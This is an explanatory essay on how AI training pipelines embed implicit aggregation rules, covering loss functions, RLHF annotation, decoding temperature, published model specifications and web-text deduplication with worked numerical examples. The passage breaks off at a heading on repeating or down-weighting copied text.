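# Implicit aggregation rules in data mixtures and loss weights

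## What an aggregation rule is and where training contains one

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's conflicting inputs into one shared outcome. Counting ballots is a familiar example. Training an artificial intelligence (AI) model also involves such a rule, because a single model learns from text and judgments produced by many people who disagree. The rule determines how much each person's input counts. Often nobody chose it, and it results from decisions that developers made for other reasons, such as how to treat duplicate web pages, whom to hire as annotators (the people, or sometimes models, that label or compare outputs) and how to average the errors that training tries to reduce. An and Du (2026) argue in their review, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, that many machine learning systems already make collective decisions in this way, often without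 anyone examining the values built into them.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens, as Xiao and Zhu (2025) explain in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more deliberately chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers.

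A further stage uses preference comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one. The developer uses many of these judgments to fit a reward model, which gives any response a score, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score higher. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of one shared truth. They argue that when annotators actually want different things, fitting the reward model is not just statistical estimation but also a way of settling the disagreement.

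All of these stages need a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits an example and that training is meant to reduce. When two examples contradict each other, no setting of the parameters makes the loss small on both. So the developer minimises the average loss over all the examples, and that average determines how the conflict is settled.

### The four parts of a rule

Most training objectives have this form:

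$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \sum_{i} w_i \, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

$\theta$ is the model's parameters, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is its output on input $x_i$, $y_i$ is the target for that input, and $\ell$ is the loss. Four things in this expression make it an aggregation rule, and a reader can look up each one in any pipeline.

1. **The unit counted** is whatever the index $i$ runs over. It gets one share of influence, and it may be a person, a label, a document, a token, a language or a benchmark.
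2. **The weight** of each unit is $w_i$. Training code often contains no such symbol because all the weights are equal, but a document that appears three times in the data still has three times the weight.
3. **The combining function** is the loss together with the sum. The loss sets how fast the cost of a miss grows with its size, and the sum could just as well be something else, such as a maximum.
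4. **The set of options** is everything the model could end up doing, which the formula writes as $\Theta$. An outcome outside that set cannot win, however many people want it.

The unit is the part of an aggregation rule that readers most easily overlook, because a formula can hide it. In *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018) wanted to learn from a conference's reviews how the community as a whole turns scores for criteria such as novelty and soundness into an overall recommendation. Their loss has two exponents. One combines the errors within each reviewer's reviews, and the other combines the resulting totals across reviewers. If the exponents are equal, the formula pools all reviews regardless of who wrote them. The unit is then the review, so a reviewer who wrote six reviews has six times as many units as a colleague who wrote one.

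### One dataset under several losses

Suppose the target is position 0 in 80% of the data and position 1 in the other 20%, and the output $m$ can be any number in between. The position could represent how cautious an answer should be.

With squared loss, the objective is $0.8\,m^2 + 0.2\,(1-m)^2$. Its slope is $2m - 0.4$, which is zero at $m = 0.2$, the mean of the data. With absolute loss, the objective is $0.8\,m + 0.2\,(1-m) = 0.2 + 0.6\,m$, which increases as $m$ moves away from 0, so the minimum is at 0, the majority's position. In general, squared loss yields the weighted mean and absolute loss yields the weighted median, a fact that *Who Matters to Whom?* (2026), an economics paper on peer effects, uses to model social norms. An absolute loss that penalizes errors more in one direction than the other yields other quantiles. If it penalizes undershooting nine times as heavily as overshooting,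 the same data yield 1, the minority's position.

One can also replace the sum with the larger of the two sides' squared losses, $m^2$ and $(1-m)^2$. Minimising this gives $m = 0.5$, where the two losses are equal.

| What training minimises | Outcome | Squared loss of the 80% | Squared loss of the 20% | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared loss | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
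| Average absolute loss | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Squared loss of the worse-off side | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The 20% have the same nominal weight, or weight on paper, in every row. Their effective weight, which is how much removing them changes the behaviour, differs between rows. Without them the outcome would be 0 in every row, so including them moves it by 0.2 under squared loss, by 0.5 under the worst-off objective and not at all under absolute loss.

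The last row follows a different principle from the other two. A utilitarian rule picks the outcome with the best sum or average over all units counted. A minimax rule picks the outcome that is best for whichever group fares worst. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, writes both as training objectives, with the loss standing for the harm a person suffers:

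$$\text{utilitarian:}\;\; \min_\theta \sum_i \ell_i(\theta) \qquad\qquad \text{minimax:}\;\; \min_\theta \max_j \frac{1}{|G_j|}\sum_{i \in G_j} \ell_i(\theta)$$

The $G_j$ are groups, and the minimax rule still averages within each one. Rigobon traces the first principle to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, and the second to John Rawls, who held that inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

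The mean and the majority outcome are both utilitarian and differ only in how fast harm grows with distance. The choice of loss determines how fast it grows, even if nobody considered the question. A developer who calls an average "neutral" has still assumed that a miss of 1 is either twice as bad as a miss of 0.5 (absolute loss) or four times as bad (squared loss).

Each principle has a standard complaint against it. The utilitarian rule accepts any loss to a few people if the many gain enough. The minimax rule ignores numbers: with a split of 99 to 1 the outcome is still 0.5. Applied to individuals instead of groups, it can let a single odd example steer the model, and Rigobon notes that a designer of this kind has to read outliers as people in need where a data scientist would discard them as noise. The two can also be blended. Rigobon's objective

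$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\lambda \ell_i(\theta)}\Big)$$

approaches the average loss when $\lambda$ is near 0 and the largest individual loss when $\lambda$ is very large. With squared loss in the 80/20 case, the outcome moves from 0.2 to about 0.33 at $\lambda = 2$ and about 0.4 at $\lambda = 5$.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, estimated the preferences of 2,387 real annotators over language model responses and calculated how each person would fare under different rules. Under the utilitarian rule, and under ordinary training on pooled labels, some people ended up worse off than with a model that chooses between responses at random. A rule that maximised total welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum removed the worst outcomes, but the higher the minimum, the more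 average welfare fell. They described responses by only fifteen features and trained no new chatbot, so the results are better evidence that some people lose out than of how many do.

The loss also affects who can gain by exaggerating. If the 20% claim to want position 5 instead of 1, the mean rises from 0.2 to 1, the position they actually want, while the median stays at 0. Noothigattu and colleagues preferred absolute loss for this and two other reasons. They proved that, within their family of losses, only the pooled absolute loss agrees with unanimous reviewers, respects clear dominance of one paper over another, and gives nobody a reason to misreport. The proof assumes that every reviewer reads every paper and that all reviewers give a paper the same criteria scores. A reply, *No Agreement Without Loss* (2022), found that modified versions of the first two properties hold for certain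 losses, but that this is not true of the protection against misreporting.

The outcome also depends on which settings are available. If the dial can only be set to 0 or 1, squared loss yields 0, the same as absolute loss. The minimax rule produces a tie, since either setting leaves one side with a loss of 1.

### Sampling and greedy decoding

A text model adds one more step, because training produces a set of probabilities and somebody still has to decide how to turn them into words.

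Suppose 80% of the documents that answer some question answer it "0" and 20% answer it "1". Pretraining uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives "0" the probability $q$, the average loss is $-0.8\log q - 0.2\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = 0.8$, so a model that fits the data perfectly reproduces the split. The same holds for a single pair of responses in a preference dataset. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) show in *Differential Voting* that the standard loss for reward models is smallest when the fitted probability equals the share of labels, so if 80% of labels favor one response, the fitted preference for it is 0.8.

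Sampling draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. With the same data, loss and parameters, the model answers "0" in 80% of conversations under sampling and in all of them under greedy decoding. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) treats decoding as a decision with its own loss. Taking the most probable output is the right policy for a loss that counts every wrong output as equally bad, however far off it is. Greedy decoding is therefore a second combining function on top of the one used in training.

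Temperature is a number that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling, by raising each one to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling them to sum to 1. At temperature 1 the split stays at 80 to 20. The answer "0" comes up 94% of the time at 0.5 and 67% at 2, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) derives greedy decoding and sampling from one objective, which weighs the model's score for a token against a term that can keep the choice spread out. An engineer can change the temperature long after training has ended, which changes how often the minority's answer appears.

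Plain sampling follows a rule that social choice theorists call a random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and does what that voter wants. Each group therefore gets its way in proportion to its size. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) connects this rule with the behaviour of pretrained language models. The "voters" there are pieces of text, so a person who wrote ten times as much has ten times the chance of being the dictator. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model fitted to pooled preference comparisons has, on average, the same effect on everyone's welfare as picking a random annotator for each query and following that annotator's choice. The proof requires that people's preferences depend linearly on a fixed list of features and that the queries in use resemble those in training. If the result holds even roughly, whoever recruits the annotators sets each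 group's weight. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) identifies a limit to the parallel. Two populations can give identical answers to every pairwise comparison and still differ in how many people favour each option most, so no method that uses only comparisons can always match those shares.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether models reproduce the split in their training data, using small models trained from scratch on mathematics problems that appeared with contradictory solutions. When half the solutions were right and the other half followed one consistent false rule, models of 3.5 to 86 million parameters gave the right solution between 46.7% and 49.3% of the probability, counting only cases where both solutions had the same length. Larger models, up to about 3 billion parameters, stayed within one percentage point of 50%. One false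 rule of a different design got a smaller share, for reasons that Krestnikov could not establish. When the wrong solutions were scattered errors with no pattern, the right solution's share rose to 59% at 86 million parameters. A solution's share of the data is therefore a good first guess at its share of the model's probability when both sides are consistent, and a worse one when one side is not.

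In the same experiments, counting only the likelier answer enlarged the majority's lead. When 60% of the data followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of head-to-head comparisons, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. These imperfect models still did not prefer the majority's answer every time.

However, greedy decoding only approximates majority rule, because it compares tokens and the same answer can begin with different tokens. Suppose that the 80% who mean "no" open with five different words, each in 16% of the documents, while the 20% who mean "yes" all open with "yes". Greedy decoding then outputs "yes". The same thing happens in elections through vote splitting, where similar candidates divide their supporters and one with fewer supporters wins. Krestnikov gives the same warning about the greedy results in those experiments, where the right answer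 can win without gaining any probability if the wrong answers take many forms.

### Where this view of losses comes from

The study of aggregation rules is called social choice theory. Its modern form dates from the 1950s, when the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless it makes one person a dictator. Every usable rule therefore violates at least one of those conditions, and different rules give different results in practice. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting methods produce three different winners from the same ballots. For this reason, the Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls the choice of method itself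 a value judgment.

In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues applied the idea to losses, using conditions from social choice theory to choose one. Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, took it up from 2023. That year, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that the standard reward-model loss ranks responses much as the Borda rule would, by how often each beats a randomly drawn rival. Conitzer and colleagues, whose paper came out of a workshop in Berkeley that December, asked which humans give feedback, what the options are and how the judgments are combined. They noted that an option could be a probability distribution over responses or a short list of answers shown side by side, rather than a single response. With such a list, every reply in the 80/20 case would include an answer for each camp. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024)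 called all methods that aggregate by minimising a loss "loss-based rules", and proved that a broad class of them can fail to respect even a unanimous preference when the reward model has a restricted form.

### Where a pipeline sets the four parts

Parts of the aggregation rule are set at many points in the training pipeline. The first question is whether the data are votes at all, since a wrong answer to a sum has no claim to a fair share. Removing duplicates from web text determines whether a page with a thousand copies counts once or a thousand times. Developers set weights directly when they assign shares to sources and languages or weight groups in the loss. Averaging over tokens, responses or prompts changes the unit counted, often through a software library's default setting. Recruitment determines which annotators have any weight, and merging their labels can erase a minority before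 training starts. The reward model's loss then combines the remaining comparisons. After training, developers can test whose data changed the model's behaviour and compare that with the nominal weights. They can also write down the rule they meant to use so that outsiders can check and contest it.

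## Deciding whether the data should be treated as votes

One can object that treating training data as votes is a category mistake. People who write web pages are not voting on how a language model should behave, and an annotator who marks a sum as wrong is reporting an error, not expressing a wish. On this view, training data are evidence about the world or simply raw material, and a developer who averages them is no more running an election than a scientist who averages ten thermometer readings. An and colleagues, who describe RLHF as a form of voting in which the loss function defines the mechanism, would then be mistaking an estimate for a decision.

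The objection is right about some data. Averaging thermometer readings makes sense because there is one temperature and the readings scatter around it. But if ten people who share an office each write down the temperature they would like, the average is a compromise between them. The arithmetic and the loss are the same in both cases, but the reasons for the disagreement differ, and we can't tell them apart from the numbers alone. Voting and evidence also overlap more than the objection implies. Conitzer and colleagues point to work on "epistemic democracy", in which people vote to settle questions of fact. So it helps to ask why a person's judgment should count at all before asking whether their label is a vote.

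### Three reasons to count an annotation

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible answers, called extension, evidence and authority.

Under the extension model, annotators stand in for the designers, who cannot judge every case themselves. The annotator's job is to guess what the designers would say, so the designers have no reason to keep a label they disagree with. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an RLHF model from 2022, mostly worked this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff when choosing annotators.

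Under the evidence model, annotators know something that the designers do not, so ignoring them would be irrational. They may know a fact, such as the right dose of a drug, or they may show what a community thinks, either as good judges of its views or as a fair sample of its members. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work on a "helpful and harmless" assistant under this model, since Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret both words as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement.

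Under the authority model, annotators count because of who they are, whether or not they are likely to be right. They act as a small legislature whose decisions bind the developer. A single annotator lacks this authority, but Coyne argues that a group can acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer consents to be bound, which developers seldom do explicitly. One example is jury learning, a 2022 method for deciding which groups of annotators determine a classifier's output and in what proportions, although the practitioner still picks the jury.

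These reasons lead to different pipelines:

| Why the annotation counts | Whom to recruit | How to check labels | How to merge disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own answers | Majority label; the rest is noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Measure agreement between annotators | Majority label is usually enough |
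| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | No agreement checks, because the community may really be split | Keep the percentages |
| Authority as representatives | A random, representative sample | No agreement checks, because the group sets the standard | Needs a moral argument; majority rule is the usual starting point |

### One joke and a 60/40 split

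Suppose 100 annotators read a joke. Sixty call it inoffensive and 40 call it offensive.

If the annotators are extending the designers' judgment, the designers can read the joke themselves. If they find it offensive, the label is "offensive" and the 60 annotators who disagreed guessed wrong. The split is mainly evidence that the instructions were unclear.

If offensiveness were a plain fact, the number of annotators would matter as much as the split. If each annotator is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, then the odds that the majority is right in a 60 to 40 split are $(0.6/0.4)^{60-40} = 1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to 1. Ten annotators who split six to four give odds of 2.25 to 1. With 100 annotators, the developer can write "inoffensive" and treat the 40 as mistaken. But these odds depend heavily on the assumption of independence.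 Annotators with similar backgrounds may share a blind spot, and Coyne notes that people outside a group often fail to anticipate what will harm it.

If the annotators are evidence about what a community finds offensive, the right label for the joke is "40% offensive". Recruiting more annotators makes that figure more precise, from roughly ±30 percentage points with ten to ±10 with a hundred, but does not move it towards zero. A majority vote would label the joke "not offensive", as if nobody in the community minded it.

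If the annotators have authority, the question is whether the model should tell the joke, and majority rule permits it. Coyne observes that majority rule is easier to defend when the same people vote on many issues and each of them sometimes wins. That defense does not help much if the 40 include nearly everyone the joke is about. A developer could give those people extra weight or a veto, but would have to justify that too.

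Coyne would treat offensiveness as evidence about community standards, a drug dose as evidence about a fact, and tone mostly as the designers' business. Which of these applies affects how the question is worded, and the wording can change how answers split before they are aggregated. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote simple rules for school meals, office clothing, pets in apartments and forum comments. Some participants said whether features named in a rule, such as high sugar content, were present, and the researchers inferred from their answers whether the item broke the rule. Others saw the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition. The share finding a violation differed between the two groups by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments and 20 for meals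 and pets, and it was usually higher among those who answered the factual question. Telling those participants what the labels were for did not remove the gap. A developer who collects factual labels to enforce a rule can therefore end up with a stricter model than the same public would want.

Some combinations of the three models are self-defeating. A developer cannot recruit annotators to represent the public and also drop those who disagree with the staff, because annotators can only represent the public if they judge independently of the staff. A company might still advertise the result as public input. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", since blame for a harmful output seems to pass to the annotators while the company keeps control. Some of the disagreement in annotation data may also come from vague instructions, which can leave people answering different questions. InstructGPT's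 annotators, for example, had to judge whether outputs were harmless without being told clearly whose idea of harm to apply.

### When an engineering choice carries a normative rule

Much of a pipeline involves no annotators at all, so it needs a more general test. An engineering choice carries a normative rule, one that a developer has to defend with reasons about what is fair and not only with accuracy figures, when three conditions hold:

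1. The inputs conflict, and no check independent of them would settle who is right.
2. People who did not choose the result have to live with it.
3. Changing the weight changes the result.

Adding more arithmetic to the data does not meet these conditions. A calculator can show which sums are right, and people who post wrong sums have no claim to see them reproduced. This holds even though web pages contain wrong sums and Krestnikov's experiments showed that the share of wrong solutions affects what a model outputs. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar distinction: in domains with objective success criteria, such as mathematics, intelligence can often substitute for detailed rules, but it does not determine which trade-offs to make between values. With a fixed training budget, however, more arithmetic means less of something else, and the test applies separately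 to whatever is displaced.

Opinions about how high taxes should be meet all three conditions. No calculation can settle the question, one model serves people on every side, and the weights affect its answers. If 80% of the text takes one view and the model reproduces that split, the other view appears in 20% of sampled answers; at equal weights it appears in half. Factual topics can also raise normative questions. Who won the 2020 US presidential election has a factual answer, but Coyne would let representative annotators decide whether a model should take a stance or decline to answer. That is debatable, since a majority could then vote to withhold a plain fact.

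A language's share of the data is a harder case. A page in Swahili does not contradict a page in Finnish, but with a fixed number of training tokens, more Swahili means less of something else, and speakers of each language have reason to want more of their own. Whether the third condition holds is an empirical question. A large enough model might lose almost nothing in Finnish when the Swahili share doubles, and then there is little to argue about. Where the loss is real, the share is a normative choice, even if it looks like a routine configuration setting. Calling the data "evidence" does not help much, because the amount of text a language has on the web does not show how well a model ought to serve its speakers.

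### Splitting the question, and putting the answers back together

Coyne mainly recommends that developers stop asking annotators one broad question. Asking whether a response is "helpful" covers correctness, tone and length, which call for different annotators and different ways of combining their answers. A developer would instead run separate pipelines, with experts for drug doses, a population sample for offensiveness and a representative panel for political controversy.

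Some evidence suggests that a single label hides a mixture. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset, annotators marked which of two responses they preferred overall, which was more helpful and which was safer. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) used each set of labels to estimate how the annotators ranked a list of principles when these conflicted. The ranking from the helpfulness labels ordered 26% of the pairs of principles differently from the ranking from the overall preferences. For the safety labels, the figure was 32%.

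However, combining the answers to separate questions may not produce the judgment a developer wanted. Balagopalan and colleagues conclude from their experiments that people judge rule violations as a whole, and that one cannot neatly rebuild those judgments from factual answers. Deciding each question by majority adds a logical problem, which Conitzer and colleagues mention as a known hazard of combining judgments. Suppose a model should decline a joke only if it targets a real group and is cruel. Ana says yes to both, Ben says it targets a group but is not cruel, and Chloe says it is cruel but targets nobody. A majority says yes to each question, so a pipeline that asks them separately declines the joke, even though Ben and Chloe would allow it if asked directly.

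A single trained model also has to combine the dimensions. Suppose response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, while response B scores 0.5 and 0.7. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety $1-w$, A has the higher weighted score whenever $w$ exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. The result also depends on the scale of the scores. If someone doubles all the safety scores, the threshold rises to 0.6, even though no annotator has changed their opinion.

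Coyne concedes the point but answers that every method faces it, because an ordinary reward model already weighs these things against each other implicitly. The developer can then ask whether the designers, some evidence or a representative group should set the weight. This seems right, although splitting does not remove the normative choice. It can gather much of that choice into a few numbers that people can look up and argue about.

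### Deciding by published specification

A developer might reply that it doesn't need to hold a vote, because it can write down how its model should behave, publish the document and take responsibility for it. OpenAI does this with its Model Spec, and Anthropic does it with *Claude's Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude.

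There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision with the developer. Coyne notes that companies have a reputational interest, and perhaps a speech interest, in how their models talk, and that this arrangement keeps somebody answerable for harm. OpenAI argues that publishing its target for model behaviour lets people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a bug. Anyone at the company can propose changes to the target, and a broad group of internal stakeholders approves the final text.

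In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) objects that publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to the people it affects. As evidence that consultation would matter, Abiri cites a 2023 experiment in which about a thousand Americans contributed principles for a constitution that overlapped by only about half with Anthropic's. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because two lists can differ without their authors disagreeing about anything. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide whose views largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they disagreed. In Coyne's terms, the respondents supplied evidence but had no authority, since OpenAI decided which changes to accept.

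Even if the developer is entitled to decide, some weighting stays implicit. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself made by aggregating principles, and that someone still has to resolve conflicts between them. OpenAI's "chain of command" ranks instructions by authority, which settles conflicts between levels but not within one. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, extracted 405 rules from the Model Spec and confirmed five conflicts between rules of equal rank. One rule is that the model should leave alone any part of a text the user did not ask it to change, and another is that code should run. These rules conflict when a user wants comments added to broken code and only code in reply.

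Five conflicts are not many, but principles can also be too vague to settle a case. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. The models diverged substantially on over 70,000 of them. Five of the models were from OpenAI and shared one published specification, but they still disagreed strongly in thousands of cases. When three of the twelve models judged whether the OpenAI models' responses complied with the specification, each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time. The requests were deliberately hard, so these figures don't show how often models disagree in everyday use. Xie and colleagues also caution that such differences can come from training or ability.

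Whoever applies the principles to particular responses decides what the principles leave open. Buyl and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge which response each of 21 principles favoured, and found that principles conflicted in 15–20% of the response pairs in two public datasets. In those pairs, the annotators' choices determined which principles took priority. Reward models trained on the annotators' choices ranked the principles much as the annotators had, but two small language models trained against the reward models ended up no closer to the annotators' ranking than they were before that training. Coyne notes that when a model does the judging instead, as in constitutional AI, it draws on its pretraining text for the meaning of a word like "harmful". The weights in the pretraining data may therefore affect how the model interprets the specification.

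A company can publish exactly how its model should answer a political question without having decided how many times a copied web page counts in training. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and lists reasons its models depart from it, including gaps in training and things the models learned by accident. Askell and colleagues write that once Anthropic has decided to create Claude, it cannot avoid shaping the model's character, because "even inaction is a kind of action". Leaving a weight unset likewise shapes the model.

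## Removing duplicates from web text

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, affects how many times a copied web page counts in training. Developers usually do it for technical reasons. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 360 million web documents, with and without its duplicates. When the duplicates were left in, more than 1% of the tokens the model produced without a prompt belonged to long passages copied word for word from the training data. Removing duplicates cut that share about tenfold.

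### Why web text repeats

Some repetition comes from ordinary publishing. News agencies sell one article to many papers, and aggregators and mirror sites copy whole pages. Lee and colleagues found two news items that were identical except that one opened with "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other with "(AP)". Near-duplicates made up 13.6% of the documents in a news dataset they examined, compared with 0.4% in English Wikipedia.

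Other repetition comes from software. Travel sites, for instance, generate a nearly identical page for each pair of airports. One 61-word passage about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in C4, even after its makers had removed some duplicates.

Repeated crawling also creates duplicates. Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that has saved snapshots of the web since 2007, and a page that stays online can appear in dozens of them. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with 184.9 billion documents from twelve years of snapshots and had 41.4 billion left after removing exact copies.

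### How deduplication works

The simplest method is exact matching. The developer computes a hash for each document, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical texts, and keeps one document per hash. Changing a single comma changes the hash, so this method misses most edited copies. Lee and colleagues therefore also searched for runs of 50 tokens that occurred in more than one document and removed the repeats.

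For near-duplicates, the usual method is MinHash, which estimates how much wording two documents share without comparing every pair in full. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used it to build FineWeb, an English dataset of 15 trillion tokens, in these steps:

1. Split each document into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity $s$ of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together.
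2. Turn each run into a number with a hash function and keep the smallest number. Any run in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, so two documents agree on it with probability $s$. Repeating this with 112 hash functions gives each document a signature of 112 numbers.
3. Divide the signature into 14 buckets of 8 numbers. Two documents match if they agree on all 8 numbers in at least one bucket.
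4. Link matching documents into clusters. If A and B both match C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and B do not match each other.
5. Keep one document from each cluster, chosen at random, and delete the rest.

The probability that two documents match is

$$P(\text{match}) = 1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

In FineWeb, the probability that two documents are flagged as duplicates is 56% at a similarity of 0.7, 77% at 0.75 and 92% at 0.8, so its "75% threshold" is a gradual rise rather than a sharp cutoff. RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset, used 450 buckets of 20 hash values each, which makes the probability rise more steeply, from about 30% at 0.7 to over 99% at 0.8.

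A small edit lowers the similarity more in a short text than in a long one. Changing one word in the middle of a text alters five runs. A 400-word article has 396 runs, so a copy with one changed word has a similarity of 391/401, or 0.98. In a 40-word comment, the same edit lowers the similarity to 31/41, or 0.76. If someone changes every twentieth word of the article, the similarity drops to about 0.6, and FineWeb's settings match the copy with the original only about one time in five.

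Semantic deduplication compares meaning rather than wording. A model turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and the developer removes documents whose embeddings are too close. Li and colleagues applied this to CuraWeb after MinHash had removed 66% of the documents, and it removed 19% of the rest. Many of the documents it removed were filled-in templates, such as salary calculators for different states.

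This method makes many mistakes. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge sample pairs, and it considered 37.5% of the pairs with a similarity of 0.99 or more not to be duplicates, and 85% of those between 0.90 and 0.92. They therefore replaced the single cutoff with a points system. Each match adds 2 to 8 points depending on its similarity, and a document is removed only if its total exceeds 10, so one close match is never enough. The false-positive rates fell to 28% and 44%, but the method still wrongly deletes a lot of text if GPT-4o's judgments are right.

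Under exact matching, each distinct text gets one vote. Under MinHash, each cluster of similarly worded texts gets one, and semantic deduplication comes closer to one vote per idea. If a thousand people independently make the same argument in their own words, they keep a thousand votes under MinHash but could lose most of them under semantic deduplication.

### An article on 1,000 sites and a blog post on one

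Suppose that an article supporting a new tax appears on 1,000 sites, and a blog post of the same length opposing it appears on one. All copies of the article match each other. The weights then depend on how the developer treats copies:

| Treatment of copies | Article : blog post | Article's share |
|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 1,000 : 1 | 99.9% |
| One copy kept in the whole dataset | 1 : 1 | 50% |
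| Logarithmic weight, $1 + \log_{10} c$ for $c$ copies | 4 : 1 | 80% |
| One copy kept in each crawl (assumptions below) | 10 : 1 | 91% |
| One copy kept in each of 20 separately processed parts | 20 : 1 | 95% |

The first row gives every copy equal weight, while the second counts each distinct text once. Logarithmic weighting falls between them, at a point that depends on the base. With base 2 instead of 10, the ratio is about 11 to 1.

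If a developer deduplicates within each crawl, a text gets one vote for every crawl in which at least one copy survives. With $T$ crawls, each of which independently captures any given page with probability $p$, a text with $c$ copies has an expected weight of

$$w(c) = T\,\big(1-(1-p)^c\big)$$

With 96 crawls and $p = 0.1$, the blog post has a weight of 9.6, while the article is almost certain to be in every crawl and has a weight of 96. If each crawl captures half of all pages, the article has only twice the weight of the blog post. Real crawls are not independent draws, but extra copies still raise a text's chance of being captured, and they stop helping once the text is in every crawl. A blog that closes or blocks the crawler gains no weight from later crawls.

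The last row results from an engineering choice. Developers often split a large dataset into parts, called shards, so that many computers can work on it at once. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that copies in different shards are never compared. With 20 shards, about 20 copies of the article remain, so the number of shards acts as a weight on the article.

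All these ratios are nominal. Copies clearly have some effect. When Lee and colleagues gave their model the first 32 tokens of a duplicated training document, it reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time if its training data still contained the duplicates. But a model can recite a passage without adopting its opinion, and the article's effective weight could be far from 1,000.

### FineWeb's experiments with global and per-crawl deduplication

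Penedo and colleagues found that global deduplication improved models little over no deduplication and left them scoring much lower than models trained on RefinedWeb, although they had expected it to give the best models. They worked backwards from the newest of 96 crawls to the oldest, removing any document that matched one in the others. This deleted up to 90% of the oldest crawls and reduced about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. To compare the datasets, they trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens and scored them on benchmarks of general knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

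To find out why, they took one crawl from 2013 and trained separate models on the text that global deduplication had kept and the text it had removed. The kept text came to about 31 billion tokens and the removed text to 460 billion, or 171 billion after they deduplicated it on its own. The model trained on the removed text did better. On inspection, they found more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted pages in the kept text.

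Deduplicating each crawl separately instead left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them matched one trained on RefinedWeb. Four lighter kinds of global deduplication, such as keeping one document per web address or one copy of each repeated line, were then tried on this data. Each removed between 71.5% and 85% of the tokens and lowered the scores.

They suggest that most of the benefit comes from removing huge clusters, with hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. A "one text, one vote" rule gives every unique page of junk the same weight as a widely copied article, and the web has a lot of unique junk. This hypothesis fits the results, but they did not test cluster sizes separately. The experiments may also understate the harm from repetition. In a simulation with 100 identical crawls, a small sample of the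 data contained few repeats, while most documents in a trillion-token sample appeared several times. A full-scale model would therefore see many more copies than the test models did.

### Repeating or down-weighting copied text

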